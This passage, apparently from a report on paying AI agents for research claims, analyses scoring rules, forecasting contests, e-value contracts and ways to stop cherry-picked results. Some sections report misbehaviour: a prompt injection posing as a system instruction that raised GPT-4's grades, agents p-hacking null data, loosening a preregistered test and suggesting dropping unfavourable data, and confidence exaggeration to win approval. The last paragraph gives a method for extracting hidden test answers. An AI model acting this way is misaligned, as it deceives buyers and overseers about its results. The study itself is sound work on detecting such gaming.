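The V-shaped rule has a larger advantage over the quadratic rule when tests are less informative. A test that moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4 is worth $10 under the V-shaped rule and $1 under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule can be worse than the best rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

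But the V-shaped rule reveals less about what a seller believes. Sellers who believe 0.55 and 0.95 place the same bet, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this. If 5% of the payment followed the quadratic rule and 95% the V-shaped one, the test would still be worth $38.80, and any misreport would lower the seller's expected payment.

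The buyer also has to know where to put the tip, which belongs at 0.2 if 20% of similar claims replicate. A bet on replication could then pay $100 if the claim replicates and $37.50 if it fails, and a bet against could pay nothing if the claim replicates and $62.50 if it fails. A seller who knows only the 20% figure expects $50 from either bet. For a buyer who does not know the base rate, Li and colleagues find that the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best available.

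Other limits on the budget lead to other rules. Chen and Yu cap the average payment instead of each payment. They find that the quadratic rule is the best smooth rule in one setting where the seller keeps adding small pieces of evidence. They also find that the logarithmic rule is best when the seller learns from repeated trials, such as tosses of a biased coin. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) looks for the lowest average payment that will buy the work, with no payment below zero.

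When one job covers several claims, paying the average of their scores can waste most of the incentive. Suppose a job covers ten independent claims, each starting at 0.5, and the work has a 10% chance of settling each one. With V-shaped payments capped at $100, averaging means the work raises the seller's expected payment by only $5. Li and colleagues propose letting the seller choose, after the work, which claim to be scored on. The work has a 65% chance of settling at least one claim, so it now raises the expected payment by about $33. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) extends the analysis to sellers who can choose which tasks to work on and who, without the right payment rule, might do one task well and neglect the rest.

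All these designs require the buyer to know something about the seller's tests or costs. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets the buyer learn by trying different rules on the same seller. The buyer's average loss per round, compared with the best rule, shrinks over time, but the paper's guarantee implies that halving it can take about eight times as many rounds. The model also assumes that the buyer sees how much effort the seller chose and that the seller considers only the current round. A buyer of AI research usually cannot see the effort, and a firm that sells thousands of claims will probably plan ahead.

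### Scoring written reports

Research findings seldom fit into one yes-or-no statement. A report on compound K might say that it slows the mould at the full dose, has no effect at half the dose and leaves the grain undamaged. The second laboratory might agree with only part of this. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses a language model to turn such texts into answers that a proper scoring rule can score. Wu and Hartline tested the method on students' reviews of each other's homework in university courses, treating the instructor's review of the same homework as the truth.

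The language model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to one assignment and lists the points they make, such as whether a proof's base case is correct. It then marks whether each review is positive or negative on each point. The share of positive marks gives the starting probability for that point. The model marks the student's review in the same way, counting silence on a point as "I don't know". A V-shaped rule then compares the student's marks with the instructor's.

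If the model reads every text correctly, an honest review earns the highest expected score. The proof assumes that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the starting probability. This assumption suits homework better than research, where "probably" is often the honest answer. If the model misreads some texts, an honest review may no longer score highest, but a student who has not looked at the homework still cannot do better on average than by saying "I don't know".

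Wu and Hartline ranked the students in three classes by their average review scores and compared these rankings with those based on the instructor's scores for the reviews and on overall course grades. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Algorithms class 1 (23 students) | Algorithms class 2 (24 students) | Mechanism design class (12 students) |
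|---|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT and instructor's scores | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 asked directly and instructor's scores | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ElicitationGPT and course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 asked directly and course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's scores and course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

These figures slightly overstate ElicitationGPT's performance, because they are for the most consistent of the four versions that Wu and Hartline tried. The classes were also small, and with 23 students, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.85. The results do not establish that ElicitationGPT ranks students better than GPT-4 does when simply asked for a score.

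The stronger argument for Wu and Hartline's method is that students can manipulate the simple approach. When Wu and Hartline added a passage to the reviews that posed as a system instruction and asked for a slightly higher score, GPT-4 raised its scores by an average of 0.10 to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, even though its prompt included a warning about such tricks. They offer a proof for their own method instead of a similar test, and when the model makes mistakes, the proof covers only students who have not read the homework. A seller who has done some of the work might still find wording that raises its score.

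A proper rule can also give scores that experts find odd. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same general method but chooses the proper rule that most closely matches the instructor's scores. On 516 reviews from the two algorithms classes, the fitted rule's scores for individual reviews had a correlation of 0.717 with the instructor's, compared with 0.294 for a version of ElicitationGPT. The fitted rule's typical error was about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, while giving every review the same average score produced an error of about 1.9. ElicitationGPT's error was about 3.1, partly because it had not been fitted to the instructor's scale.

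The 516 reviews cover 22 assignments, or about 23 reviews each, and the rule has several adjustable numbers for every point on an assignment's list, so some of the close fit could be luck. Both methods also need a batch of similar tasks with expert reviews to supply the points and starting probabilities. A buyer who orders hundreds of similar laboratory tests could build one, but a new kind of finding would not have one. And because these methods treat the checker's text as the truth, the seller earns most by predicting what the checker will write, including the checker's mistakes.

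### What the guarantee assumes

A proper rule makes an honest probability the seller's best report only if the claim is settled and the seller cannot influence the settlement. A buyer who replicates only the claims with high reported probabilities violates these conditions, because claims with low reports are then never settled.

The seller must also care only about its average payment. In the first table, a report of 0.5 guarantees $75, and a cautious seller may prefer that to an honest report that pays $76 on average but could pay less than $75.

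Finally, the seller must have no other stake in what it reports. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves that honesty is the best report for an AI system under one family of scoring rules, but the proof doesn't cover systems with goals beyond the score. Sellers of research usually have such a goal, since a buyer will pay more for a claim at 0.95 than at 0.6. Under the $100 rule, exaggerating by five percentage points costs the seller only 25 cents on average, so even a slightly higher sale price could make it worthwhile.

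## When do scoring rules stop rewarding the truth?

A buyer who can afford only a few replications will want to use them on promising claims. Suppose it tests only the claims that sellers report at 0.7 or above, and pays for those by the $100 quadratic rule. A seller who thinks its claim has a 40% chance of replicating earns nothing by reporting 0.4, because the buyer doesn't test the claim. If it reports 0.7, it earns $91 if the claim replicates and $51 if it fails, or $67 on average. Even a seller who knows that its claim is false earns $51. Every seller will report at least 0.7, so the buyer will test every claim.

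Proper scoring rules also stop rewarding the truth when sellers compete for a single prize, choose their own claims, want to make a sale, or dislike risk. All of these problems have known remedies, but each remedy has a drawback.

### When reports decide what gets tested

Economists know this problem from decision markets, in which a company asks experts to forecast how each of its options would turn out and then picks one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profiting and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert who earns money by improving these forecasts agrees about wind but gives solar only a 1/3 chance. If the expert says so, the company picks wind, nobody finds out how solar would have done, and the expert earns nothing.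 If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn about $11 (on the $100 scale) for correcting the solar forecast.

According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), changing the scoring rule does not reliably help as long as the company always picks the option with the highest forecast. The remedy is to give every option some chance of being tried and to divide the payment by that chance. For example, the buyer could test every claim reported at 0.7 or above and a random tenth of the rest, and pay ten times the usual amount for claims in that tenth. A seller who honestly reports 0.4 then has a one-in-ten chance of earning either $640 or $840, depending on the test result. Its expected payment is $76, the same as if the buyer tested every claim.

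Chen and colleagues compare the buyer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded. Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being tested, since experts have no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will ever test.

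The table shows what a seller with a belief of 0.4 earns on average. The last row shows a different remedy, a fee for each test.

| What the buyer does | Seller reports 0.4 | Seller reports 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only reports of 0.7 or above | $0 | $67 |
| Tests every claim | $76 | $67 |
| Tests a tenth of the lower reports and pays tenfold | $76 | $67 |
| Tests only reports of 0.7 or above, for a $79 fee | $0 | −$12 |

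Random testing is expensive. If sellers report 1,000 claims below 0.7, testing a tenth of them at $4,000 each costs $400,000, all for claims the buyer did not want. Testing one in a hundred costs only $40,000, but a single payment can then reach $10,000. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) warn in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that small probabilities make payments erratic and the buyer's worst possible loss large. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would move this risk to a third party. A buyer of research only has to test doubtful claims, whereas a company in a decision market must sometimes carry out an option that it expects to do badly.

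The fee is simpler, and it works if the buyer only wants to know which claims are above 0.7. An honest seller with a belief of exactly 0.7 expects to earn $79, so a $79 fee leaves it with nothing on average. After the fee, a seller with a belief of 0.9 makes $12 on average, while sellers with beliefs below 0.7 lose money on average if they exaggerate. They have no reason to report how weak their claims are, but the buyer does not need to know. The drawback is that a seller who reports 0.9 and turns out to be wrong owes $60.

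Two other remedies avoid random tests. In one, proposed by Wang and Pfeiffer, experts forecast a signal that the buyer will observe whatever it decides to do next. A buyer of research could run a cheap, rough assay on every claim and pay sellers for predicting the result. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal was right two-thirds of the time, and agents that learned by trial and error did about as well as a calculation that used everyone's information. However, sellers paid for predicting a rough assay would also have to predict its mistakes.

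In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose paying the expert with shares in the buyer's project. The expert then gains when the project succeeds, so it recommends the best option. If the buyer sells the shares at rising prices, the expert stops buying when the price passes its estimate of their value, which reveals that estimate. They prove that the buyer cannot reward accuracy about anything other than this value, such as the probability of one particular outcome, without distorting the recommendation. Shares would suit a seller whose compound goes into one large grain store better than they would suit a seller of basic research, which may never produce a measurable profit.

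### When only the best forecaster wins a prize

Many forecasting contests award one prize for the highest total score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who give an event an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which it considers 20% likely. If the first reports above 90% while the second stays honest, the first wins if the event happens, which it considers 80% likely. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

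Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, modelled both the games and the entries others were likely to submit. Landgraf then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, because only those places won prizes.

A buyer cannot simply correct for exaggeration, because some contestants distort their reports in the opposite direction. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that a forecaster who is much better than the rest should move its reports towards theirs. This makes an upset less likely, and it helps the forecaster even in contests with many events.

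Witkowski and colleagues propose awarding the prize by lottery. Each of n sellers starts with a 1/n chance. The market operator then adds 1/n times the difference between the seller's quadratic score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score of the others. Suppose two sellers honestly report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 for an event. The first has a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not, which averages 50.5% under its own beliefs. Reporting 0.95 instead would lower that average to 49.4%. Honesty is best because a seller cannot change the others' scores, so its chance of winning is itself a proper score.

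But this prize goes to the most accurate seller only slightly more often than it would by chance. For contests with many claims, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each claim and give the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent claims, the most accurate seller almost certainly wins.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, calculate how many claims a contest needs to pick a seller close to the best. Suppose a contest has 100 sellers, and the buyer wants a 95% chance of picking one whose average score is within $10 per claim of the best. Their formula guarantees this with about 440,000 claims. If every seller were honest regardless of incentives and the highest total won, about 1,500 would be enough. They also propose a compromise in which each seller's chance of winning changes only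 gradually with its reports. Small misreports may then benefit a seller but large ones never do, and the number of claims needed grows about as slowly as it would with honest sellers.

A buyer can avoid this problem by paying each seller according to its own score. Witkowski and colleagues note that contests use single prizes partly for publicity and partly to avoid making many small payments. An automated market could make small payments cheaply, so it has less need for a single prize.

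### When sellers pick trivial claims

Sellers of research usually choose which claims to offer. Under the quadratic rule, the safest way to earn nearly $100 is to offer a claim everybody already knows is true. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same problem with recommendations. An expert scored by the quadratic rule will recommend an option that is certain to go badly instead of a better one whose outcome is hard to predict.

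A buyer can avoid this by paying only for improvement over a forecast it already has. If that baseline is b, the seller reports r, and the result is x (1 if the claim replicates and 0 if not), the payment is

100 × [(x − b)² − (x − r)²].

This is the seller's quadratic score minus the baseline's score. The seller's report does not affect the baseline's score, so the seller still expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief. If that belief is p and the baseline is b, it expects to earn $100 × (p − b)². With a baseline of 0.99 and a belief of 0.995, that is a quarter of a cent. With a baseline of 0.2 and a belief of 0.8, the seller gains $60 if the claim replicates and loses $60 if it fails, so it expects to earn $36.

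The baseline could be the replication rate of similar claims, or it could come from other forecasters. Chen and colleagues describe markets in which each forecaster is paid for improving on the previous forecast. The intermediate scores cancel, so a buyer who starts the market at 0.5 never pays more than $25 in total, however many forecasters take part. But they warn that someone who can forecast twice may profit by misleading the others first and correcting them later. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) instead compare each forecaster's score with the average score of the others. The gains and losses then sum to zero, so the buyer pays nothing unless it adds a subsidy.

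Improvement over a baseline measures how much the seller knows that others do not, but it does not measure how useful that knowledge is. A seller could weigh a pebble and offer the claim that it weighs more than 50 grams. With a baseline of 0.5, the seller earns $25 for a fact nobody needs, and an AI agent could produce thousands of such claims. The buyer still has to choose the questions or scale the payment to the answer's value.

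### When sellers also want the sale

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns a score for the accuracy of its stated confidence and a separate reward if that confidence is high enough for a human to approve its plan. The paper proves that an agent that cannot do some tasks reliably cannot always meet three goals at once: choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence honestly and acting without being stopped.

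Similarly, with the quadratic score and a fixed threshold, a seller who wants a buyer's approval will exaggerate whenever approval is worth more than the loss in its score. Under the $100 rule, a seller who believes 0.4 but reports 0.7 loses $9 on average, and one who believes 0 but reports 0.7 loses $49. A seller who values a sale at more than $49 will report at least 0.7 whatever it believes.

The buyer can respond by raising both the threshold and the scoring payments. Suppose it wants only claims that are at least 60% likely to be true, and a sale is worth $5,000 to the seller. If the maximum scoring payment is $50,000 and the threshold is about 0.92, exaggerating enough to reach the threshold is barely worthwhile for a seller whose belief is 0.6, and not worthwhile for anyone below that. The buyer then gets the claims it wants, although every seller between 0.6 and 0.92 reports 0.92.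 This is very expensive, since a seller whose belief is 0.6 would expect to collect about $33,000 in scoring payments on a $5,000 sale. It also fails if the maximum scoring payment is below $31,250, because even a threshold of 1 would then let in some weaker claims.

The proof assumes that approval is worth the same to the agent whether or not its claim turns out to be right. That holds when the buyer pays on acceptance, but a buyer can choose a different contract. Suppose the buyer accepts claims reported at 0.6 or above, pays the seller $5,000 if a claim replicates, and collects $7,500 from the seller if it fails. Sellers then expect to profit from a sale only if they believe the chance of replication is above 60%, so wanting a sale no longer conflicts with honesty. Without the penalty, even if the buyer waits for replication before paying, a seller with a belief of 0.1 still expects $500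 from a sale, while exaggerating to 0.6 costs it only $25 under the $100 rule.

Two other assumptions affect how well the result applies to a market. In the model, the agent receives a score on every task, including rejected ones, but a buyer who never tests rejected claims gives sellers even more reason to exaggerate. The model also covers a single decision, whereas a regular buyer can compare a seller's past reports with the results. According to a formula in the paper, with 5% error rates, it takes about 70 tested claims to detect exaggeration of 30 percentage points and about 600 to detect 10 points, which would cost $2.4 million at $4,000 a test.

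Lovén and colleagues also suggest getting the probability from a separate critic that earns nothing from approval. The critic must know as much as the agent it assesses, so in a market it would need the seller's code and logs. Chen and colleagues mention another approach, compensating experts when the buyer makes a choice they dislike. For a buyer of research, this would mean paying sellers for rejected claims, which would attract more bad claims.

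Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment, mainly with a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The model answered 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding up to 32 times each, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. A program then selected the answer with the highest combined payoff for accurate confidence and for confidence that cleared a threshold. With a large bonus for clearing the threshold, the confidence error of the selected answers was 41% higher than with no bonus. At a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers to hard questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection.

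The exaggeration came from the selection program, which had access to the correct answers, and not from the model. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of the payoffs, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it were told the rules. It is closer to a case where an owner runs an agent many times and submits whichever result pays best.

### When sellers are cautious or cannot pay for losses

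A cautious seller may report 0.5 for a certain $75 even if honesty would pay more on average. In Liu and Saona's example, a seller whose belief is 0.75 would average $81.25 by reporting it. They measure caution with a number θ, and value an uncertain payment Z at −(1/θ) × ln E[e^(−θZ)], where E means the average. At θ = 0.03 per dollar, a seller would accept a certain $21.50 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is very cautious for such small sums. With a belief of 0.75, this seller would do best to report about 0.61.

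If the buyer knows θ, it can adjust the payments so that the seller does best by reporting honestly. For this seller, an adjusted quadratic rule would pay $73.83 or $17.91 for a report of 0.75, depending on the outcome, and $41.57 either way for a report of 0.5. But if the buyer is wrong about θ and the seller is not cautious at all, the same payments would lead the seller to report about 0.98 instead of 0.75. Liu and Saona prove that a rule that works for every level of caution can reveal little more than which outcome the seller thinks is more likely.

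Liu and Saona, discussing earlier work, note that a lottery can keep even cautious sellers honest. Instead of paying money directly, the buyer uses the score as the seller's chance of winning a fixed $100 prize. A seller that believes the probability is 0.75 then has an 81.25% chance of winning if it reports 0.75, and a 75% chance if it reports 0.5. Any seller that prefers a better chance of winning will therefore report honestly. The lottery contest that Witkowski and colleagues designed has the same advantage.

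When an AI agent sells claims, its owner's attitude to risk probably matters most, because the owner receives the money and can adjust the agent's reports before sending them. An owner who sells 1,000 independent claims, each with a 75% chance of being true, would earn about $81,250 and typically be within $700 of that, so that owner has little reason to be cautious. An owner with only a few claims, or with many that depend on the same flawed dataset, faces more risk. Random testing adds to the risk by making payments rarer and larger.

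The model's own habits matter if the owner passes on its reports unchanged. Training can create these habits unintentionally. Training a model to stay above a minimum score encourages it to avoid risk, whereas training it to maximise its average score does not. Instructions could have a similar effect. An owner could test for these habits by giving the agent claims with known odds under different payment rules and checking whether its reports change.

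Caution makes sellers understate their confidence, but a seller who cannot be made to pay for its losses has an incentive to overstate it. Suppose the buyer pays for improvement over a baseline forecast of 0.2, and a seller has nothing to add to that forecast. If the seller reports 1, it earns $64 if the claim replicates and owes $96 if the claim fails, for an average loss of $64. But if it can abandon its account after a failure, it keeps the $64 one time in five and never pays the $96, so it gains $12.80 on average. The buyer could add $96 to every payment so that no seller ever owes money, but then a seller who repeated the baseline would collect $96 for every claim. To avoid both problems, the buyer has to take a deposit before the test.

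## How can a buyer avoid paying for lucky results?

A deposit makes a failed test expensive for the seller, but some false claims will still pass by chance. Researchers usually limit this risk with a significance threshold. They calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as theirs if the effect did not exist, and report a finding if the p-value is below 5%. A seller that tests one useless compound then has a 5% chance of a false positive. If it tests twenty, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

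Each extra analysis used to take a researcher days. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent fitted 100 statistical models to a data set in about 15 minutes for $1.68, then chose one to report. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier models simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The models reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time.

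Agents also search selectively without such a request. Miao and colleagues gave agents only a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Agents with opposite beliefs reported opposite effects, even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Panels of human experts checked 40 reports, and most of the panel agreed with the reviewer on 31 of them. A buyer is therefore unlikely to spot this kind of selection by reading the report.

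### When a false claim is worth selling

Suppose a study costs the seller c, and the buyer pays R if the seller's claim passes a statistical test. If false claims pass with probability α, a seller who knows that its claim is false expects to make αR − c, so it loses money on average only when αR is below c. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derived this condition for regulators, who can meet it by setting the significance threshold below c/R.

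Suppose a buyer pays R = $10,000 for a claim that passes a test at a significance threshold of α = 0.05. Testing a false claim then brings in $500 on average, before the cost of the study. That deters a seller whose study costs $5,000 but not one whose agent can run it for $5. To deter the second seller, the buyer would have to lower α below 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A study of a true claim would then need about 2.8 times as many measurements as at 0.05 to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

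If every try costs the same, letting a seller repeat the study does not change whether testing a false claim is profitable on average. At a threshold of 0.05, a seller with a false claim needs twenty tries on average to get a pass. Twenty tries cost $100,000 at $5,000 each and $100 at $5 each, so if a pass earns $10,000, the seller loses money in the first case and profits in the second.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial in which 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones win approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested twenty useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

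Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts c/R at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, so the usual 5% threshold is stricter than deterrence requires. This does not hold for the most profitable drugs. Bates and colleagues consider a drug worth $10 billion and trials costing $50 million in total. If the regulator demands two successes, a company with a placebo loses $44 million on average. If the regulator accepts one success in two trials, which is looser than usual practice, the company gains $444 million on average.

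Tetenov's argument is most persuasive when the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited. Tetenov admitted that this assumption might seem far-fetched, but it is much more plausible for AI agents. The argument also requires the buyer to know what the study cost, and a seller could claim that a $5 run cost $5,000.

A seller can also spread one cost over many claims. Suppose a $5,000 data set supports 1,000 separate claims, each worth $10,000 if it passes. Each claim then costs $5, so the threshold must again fall to 0.0005. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, show that the buyer should divide the threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction) when extra tests cost nothing, but needs no correction when costs rise in proportion to the number of tests. Their model assumes that the researcher declares every test in advance, so the buyer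 knows how many there are.

A seller's decision to run an expensive study is evidence that the seller expects it to succeed. A seller will spend $5,000 for a chance at $10,000 only if it thinks that chance is above 50%. If the study costs $5, the seller need only think the chance is above 0.05%, so its decision to run the study is much weaker evidence. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows how a regulator can use this evidence when it interprets a trial.

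### Stricter thresholds for hidden tries

A buyer who doesn't know how many tries lie behind a result could estimate the number. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, model a researcher who collects new samples until one is significant or a deadline arrives. A stricter threshold makes the researcher try more often, so the correction has to allow for the extra tries that it causes. If γ is the chance of finishing a try before the deadline, the threshold that keeps the true error rate at α is

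α × (1 − γ) / (1 − αγ).

The estimate of γ comes from the share of social and medical studies that researchers abandon before getting results. At a typical value of 0.8, a 5% threshold becomes about 1%, so the rule of thumb is to use one-fifth of the usual threshold.

That rule applies to people with jobs and deadlines. For an agent with γ = 0.999, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.00005, and the threshold falls to zero as γ approaches 1. The table shows how often a false claim passes if an operator runs 1,000 independent studies of it and submits only the best.

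| Test the buyer applies | One study | Best of 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% threshold (the one-fifth rule) | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% threshold | 0.05% | 39% |
| 5% threshold on one new study that the seller does not run | 5% | 5% |

In the third row, the operator has a 39% chance of being paid $10,000, but running 1,000 studies at $5 each costs $5,000, so the operator loses about $1,100 on average. A new study protects the buyer better because the operator cannot pick from results that do not exist yet.

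### Payment in proportion to the evidence

When payment depends only on passing a threshold, a result that barely passes earns as much as an overwhelming one. Bates and colleagues propose a contract that pays more for stronger evidence. In their model, the seller bears the cost C of a trial. For cheap AI research, C can instead be an entry fee that the seller pays the buyer before the study begins. Afterwards the buyer pays C × E, where E is an e-value. An e-value is a measure of evidence calculated from the data. It is never negative and averages at most 1 when the claim is false.

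On average, a seller with a false claim therefore gets back at most its fee and loses what it spent on the study. Running a thousand such studies multiplies the loss. Bates and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a contract never pays a negative amount and a seller with a false claim can never profit on average, the payment divided by C is an e-value.

Suppose a laboratory tests compound K on ten pairs of grain samples, treating one sample in each pair. E starts at 1, and the laboratory multiplies it by 1.6 whenever the treated sample has less mould and by 0.4 whenever it has more. If K does nothing, each outcome happens half the time, so the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1 and E also averages 1. The table shows the payments for a $100 fee.

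| Pairs in which K does better | Payment | Chance if K is useless | Chance if K wins 80% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | $11 or less | 62.3% | 3.3% |
| 6 | $43 | 20.5% | 8.8% |
| 7 | $172 | 11.7% | 20.1% |
| 8 | $687 | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| 9 | $2,749 | 1.0% | 26.8% |
| 10 | $10,995 | 0.1% | 10.7% |

If the compound is useless, the payment averages exactly $100, and the seller recovers its fee less than one time in five. If K wins 80% of pairs, the payment averages about $2,165.

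A fixed price can also be an e-value contract. If the buyer pays $10,000 for a claim that passes at the 5% threshold, a false claim brings in $500 on average, so a $500 entry fee removes the profit. The buyer then doesn't need a stricter threshold, even when an agent run costs only $5. A seller whose claim has an 80% chance of passing still expects to make $7,500 before its own costs.

Sellers may want to check the data repeatedly and stop a trial at the first good result, which produces more false positives with an ordinary significance test. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, prove that sellers still cannot profit from false claims if E averages at most 1 no matter when the seller stops. The running product for compound K has this property.

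They also show how to pay in instalments that the seller keeps even if later data are bad. When a claim is false, the chance that E ever reaches a given level is at most 1 divided by that level. If the seller pays a $100 fee, the buyer could pay $500 when E first reaches 10 and another $2,500 when it first reaches 50. The expected payment for a false claim is then at most $500/10 + $2,500/50 = $100, which is no more than the fee.

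The buyer has to be careful about what it lets the seller choose. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a seller who is free to state how noisy its measurements are can profit from a false claim. Under one standard payment formula, if the claimed effect is as large as the noise, a seller with a false claim who understates the noise by 20% receives, on average, 55% more than the fee. Under the same formula, a seller with a true claim earns more on average by exaggerating the effect. Ramdas designs contracts that remove both incentives. Bates and colleagues also point out that a seller who dislikes risk may refuse a contract even though its claim is true.

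None of this works if the seller can produce the data before paying. A seller that privately ran the ten-pair trial 1,000 times on a useless compound would have a 62% chance of at least one perfect score. If it could then pay $100 and submit its best trial, it would collect about $7,900 on average. Ramdas assumes that the seller commits to its report before a verifiable experiment, and considers deliberate manipulation of data "arguably impossible to handle". For compound K, the second laboratory would have to run the trial after the seller paid.

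### Registered plans and complete logs

A buyer can also prevent selection by making the seller register its analysis plan, including the rule for deciding whether the claim passed, before it has any data. In one run described in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the test an agent had planned gave a result that was not significant, so the agent used a looser rule for its verdict. A buyer can prevent this by applying the registered rule to the results instead of relying on the seller's verdict.

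Registration alone does little to stop an operator with thousands of agents from registering 1,000 plans and showing the buyer only the one that worked. The hashes that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make this easier, because they conceal each plan's contents. To prevent this, the registry would have to show how many plans each seller had filed and what happened to each one.

Registration also fails if the seller can see the results first. This is a particular problem when a language model does the measuring, for example by judging from food diaries whether people ate less. The seller can privately try different prompts until one gives the desired answer, then register that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register a plan and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

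A test of this method used two tasks with no real effect, 20 models, and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect failed to appear on the next model about 73% of the time. That rate stayed at 60% or more when a simulated cheat chose the combination strategically. This protection is useful, but an operator selling thousands of claims could still profit from the false effects that recur, and every seller has to wait for a new model.

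A complete log would show the failed tries directly. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that agents helping a company's staff with experiments sometimes suggested dropping days with unfavourable data. The company now audits the sessions for such suggestions, which it can do because it holds the logs. An outside seller, however, can run 1,000 tries and hand over only the log of the best one.

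Gunsilius and colleagues instead reset the agent, rerun it on many random subsamples of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose it does so in 20% of all reruns but in 50% of those where the analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally. The agent is then 2.5 times as likely to choose the analysis when chance makes the result look that strong, so the correction multiplies a reported p-value of 0.03 by 2.5, giving 0.075. In simulations, this correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%.

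The method assumes that nobody changed the agent's instructions after seeing results. If an operator runs 1,000 agents and picks one, rerunning only that agent doesn't account for the selection. The buyer would have to rerun all 1,000 and repeat the selection, whether a program or a person made it.

Miao and colleagues propose a check that works without the seller's log. The buyer has its own agents analyse the same data in many reasonable ways, then calculates the share of their results that are at least as extreme as the seller's. When 42 human teams analysed the same immigration data, 13.5% of their reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of reasonable analyses. The check would expose an operator that had searched through thousands of analyses, though it could also penalise a seller whose unusual method was better. It would not expose an operator that had collected 1,000 data sets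 and submitted the luckiest, because most analyses of a lucky data set will agree with the seller's result.

### Hidden test data

A buyer can detect both kinds of luck by testing results on new data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a logged search for forecasting methods with a final test on data held back from the search. The hidden tests that guard against reward hacking also protect buyers of algorithms or predictions from paying for lucky results.

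But each score the buyer reveals gives away a little about the hidden answers. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a seller submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The seller then flips every answer in the sets that score below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question across all the sets. The combined answers would score about 79% on the test, but only 50% on new questions.

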